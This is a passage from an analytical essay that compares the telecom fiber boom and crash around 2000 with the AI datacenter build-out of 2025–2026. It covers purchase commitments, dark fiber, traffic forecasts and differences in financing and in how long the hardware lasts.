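A purchase commitment therefore doesn't guarantee that the buyer will take the goods, though backing out costs money. Cisco paid suppliers to release it from its commitments, and they accepted less than it had budgeted. An AI lab in trouble would probably try to do the same with its cloud contracts.

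The commitments also reflected past shortages more than future demand. Cisco made them because it had already run short of supplies, and long lead times forced it to guess how much it would need. Anthropic cites a shortage too, which is good evidence of demand today, but Cisco's customers had also wanted more than it could supply.

Cisco's annual sales figures showed only slower growth while its quarterly sales collapsed. Sales rose 55% in its 2000 financial year and another 18% in 2001, even though they declined in the second half of 2001. The company went from a profit of $2.7 billion to a loss of $1.0 billion.

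### How much fiber went unused

Estimates of the money spent are rough. Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* puts the total at around $2 trillion between 1995 and 2000. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, written during the crash, reports that the industry owed $650 billion and had already defaulted on $14 billion of bonds that year.

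By 2002, companies were using only 2.7% of the fiber they had laid in the previous few years, according to Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech 'glut'?*. Fortune (2025) reports that 85% to 95% of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still unused, or "dark", four years after the crash. Both are press figures that measure strands of fiber rather than the traffic those strands could carry. New equipment let one strand carry many signals at once, so companies could handle much more traffic without using more strands. One engineer in the mailing-list discussion blames this for part of the glut.

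If 2.7% of the fiber was in use and each strand's capacity stayed the same, traffic would fill the rest in a little over five years if it doubled every year, or in about 17 months if it doubled every hundred days. Investors who believed the hundred-day claim could therefore see the idle fiber as a sensible reserve. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *Growth of the Internet*, write that the crash came when investors realized that capacity, including what was still under construction, greatly exceeded traffic.

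Prices fell so far that Global Crossing tried to sell its surplus capacity for "pennies on the dollar," as the chairman of the House hearing put it. Its bankruptcy filing in January 2002 was the fourth-largest in US history at the time. Its investors lost $54 billion, and nearly 10,000 employees lost their jobs. WorldCom's bankruptcy the same year was the largest to that date. Revenue at Ciena, an optical equipment supplier, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million, according to Fortune.

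Odlyzko's impression, from talking to network engineers, is that companies never used much of this fiber, because better fiber came on the market. This contradicts the common claim that the internet eventually used it all. At least in some cases, companies did use the empty pipes in the ground. They commonly buried four pipes and put fiber in only one, so they could later pull new fiber through the other three. When Odlyzko asked engineers for firm data, their answers conflicted. One thought that most of the long-distance fiber should still be usable, while another knew of a city that was abandoning its old fiber for newer cable.

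### What a forecaster of internet use would have got right

The internet carried 10,000 to 16,000 terabytes in December 1999 and 40,000 to 70,000 in December 2001. The hundred-day rule, applied to the 1999 figure, would have forecast about 1.6 million to 2.5 million terabytes for December 2001, more than 35 times the actual traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko's yearly doubling would have forecast 40,000 to 64,000.

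A year later, forecasters could have made the opposite mistake. By December 2000, share prices had fallen and some of the new carriers were bankrupt. A forecaster who concluded from this that internet use would stop growing would have predicted half the true figure for December 2001. The bankruptcies would also have misled forecasters about the longer term. *The Growth Rate* reports that, while the companies carrying the traffic were failing, studies of that traffic led to the prediction that it would keep doubling for a decade or more.

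The financial signals were therefore wrong about revenue and about when the capacity would be needed, but they were right that people would use the internet far more. Traffic data showed the growth in use, but a forecaster also had to compare traffic with fiber capacity to judge profits and foresee the crash in share prices.

Railroads are a second example of a boom that returned after builders failed, although the evidence is thinner. According to InternetNews, American railroad building after the Civil War went through two cycles of boom and bust, which ended in the depressions of 1873 and 1893. The first crash therefore did not mean that the country had finished building railroads. InternetNews considered the comparison with telecom fair, at least as a guide to how many companies would fail.

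Internet use could keep growing after the telecom crash because the fiber already in the ground was enough for years. AI research has much less room to grow without new construction. If building had stopped at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic had taken over everyone else's machines, their compute could have grown five- to sevenfold. At fourfold growth a year, that would have lasted little more than a year at best. A collapse in spending would therefore slow the growth of research compute far sooner than the telecom crash could have slowed the internet.

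### Whether the AI build-out is a repeat

People who compare the two booms disagree mostly about which differences matter.

| | Telecom, about 2000 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Carriers with heavy debts, some of them owed to suppliers | Mainly the largest technology companies, with more debt at neoclouds and behind Anthropic's chips and buildings |
| How full the capacity is | 2.7% of recently laid fiber in use by 2002 | Nearly full in the spring, with signs of a surplus in November |
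| How long the assets last | Decades for pipes and some fiber | About five or six years for chips, longer for buildings and power |
| Who buys | Many carriers, often new and small | A few labs and cloud companies |
| How outsiders measure demand | Claims with no hard data behind them | Published revenue and companies' own token counts |

Fortune called the parallels "unmistakable" in September 2025. The same month, IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reported financial analysts' worries that AI was in a bubble like that of 1998 to 2000. It put big tech companies' planned spending at $364 billion to $400 billion. By 2026 expected spending had nearly doubled. The increase makes a large loss possible, but it doesn't show whether the machines will sit idle. The earlier warnings were followed by a shortage in early 2026, so anyone who had expected a glut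 by then was wrong about the timing.

Alderson examined the telecom crash in detail and concluded that the fundamentals of the two booms are completely different. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a June research note, reaches a more mixed conclusion. It finds that companies are funding the AI build-out mostly from the cash their businesses generate, with less debt than the telecom companies used, but that expensive, short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost than it did for fiber.

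The first of these differences mainly affects who would suffer. A company that spends its own cash can lose a lot of money without going bankrupt, so its machines would keep running and its orders might fall less abruptly. But this describes Microsoft or Google much better than Nscale or the lenders behind Anthropic's chips. As in the telecom boom, suppliers are helping to finance their customers, and Broadcom's guarantees expose it to losses much as Lucent's loans exposed Lucent.

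The short life of chips makes an AI glut worse for the owners and less useful to later buyers. If compute per dollar improves 30% a year, a chip that stands idle for five years loses almost three-quarters of its market value. Telecom companies' buried pipes could still take new fiber years later. Their closest equivalents in AI are buildings and power connections, which would still be useful for the next generation of chips. A lab that survived a crash could therefore get cheap machines for a few years and cheap sites for longer.

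The telecom boom had many buyers, but the carriers were less independent than they seemed. Many had borrowed from the same suppliers and believed the same growth figure, so they failed together. Compute has only a few buyers today, which seems riskier but at least makes it easier to know whom to watch, and Anthropic's finances are now public.

Divergent Compute's *Dark Fiber, Again* identifies the turn in a boom as the moment when "capacity started hunting demand," and treats a large company's decision in 2026 to rent out its excess AI compute as the equivalent of dark fiber. This test is too loose, because spare capacity that finds a buyer at a high price, as SpaceX's first Colossus data center did, is evidence of a shortage. SpaceX's lower rents in November and Anthropic's return of some chips fit the test better, because the seller had to accept less.

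AI forecasters' clearest advantage over telecom forecasters is that they can measure demand better. Most internet providers in 2000 did not publish their traffic, whereas Anthropic publishes its revenue, and outside groups test what the models can do. Token counts deserve more suspicion, because the companies choose what to count and because growth of tenfold a year is close to the doubling every hundred days once claimed for internet traffic. The internet's burst of growth in 1995 and 1996 was real too, but forecasters wrongly assumed it would last. Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed from twelvefold over a year to a pace of less than fivefold, so anyone who still uses the older rate to plan for 2028 is making the same mistake.
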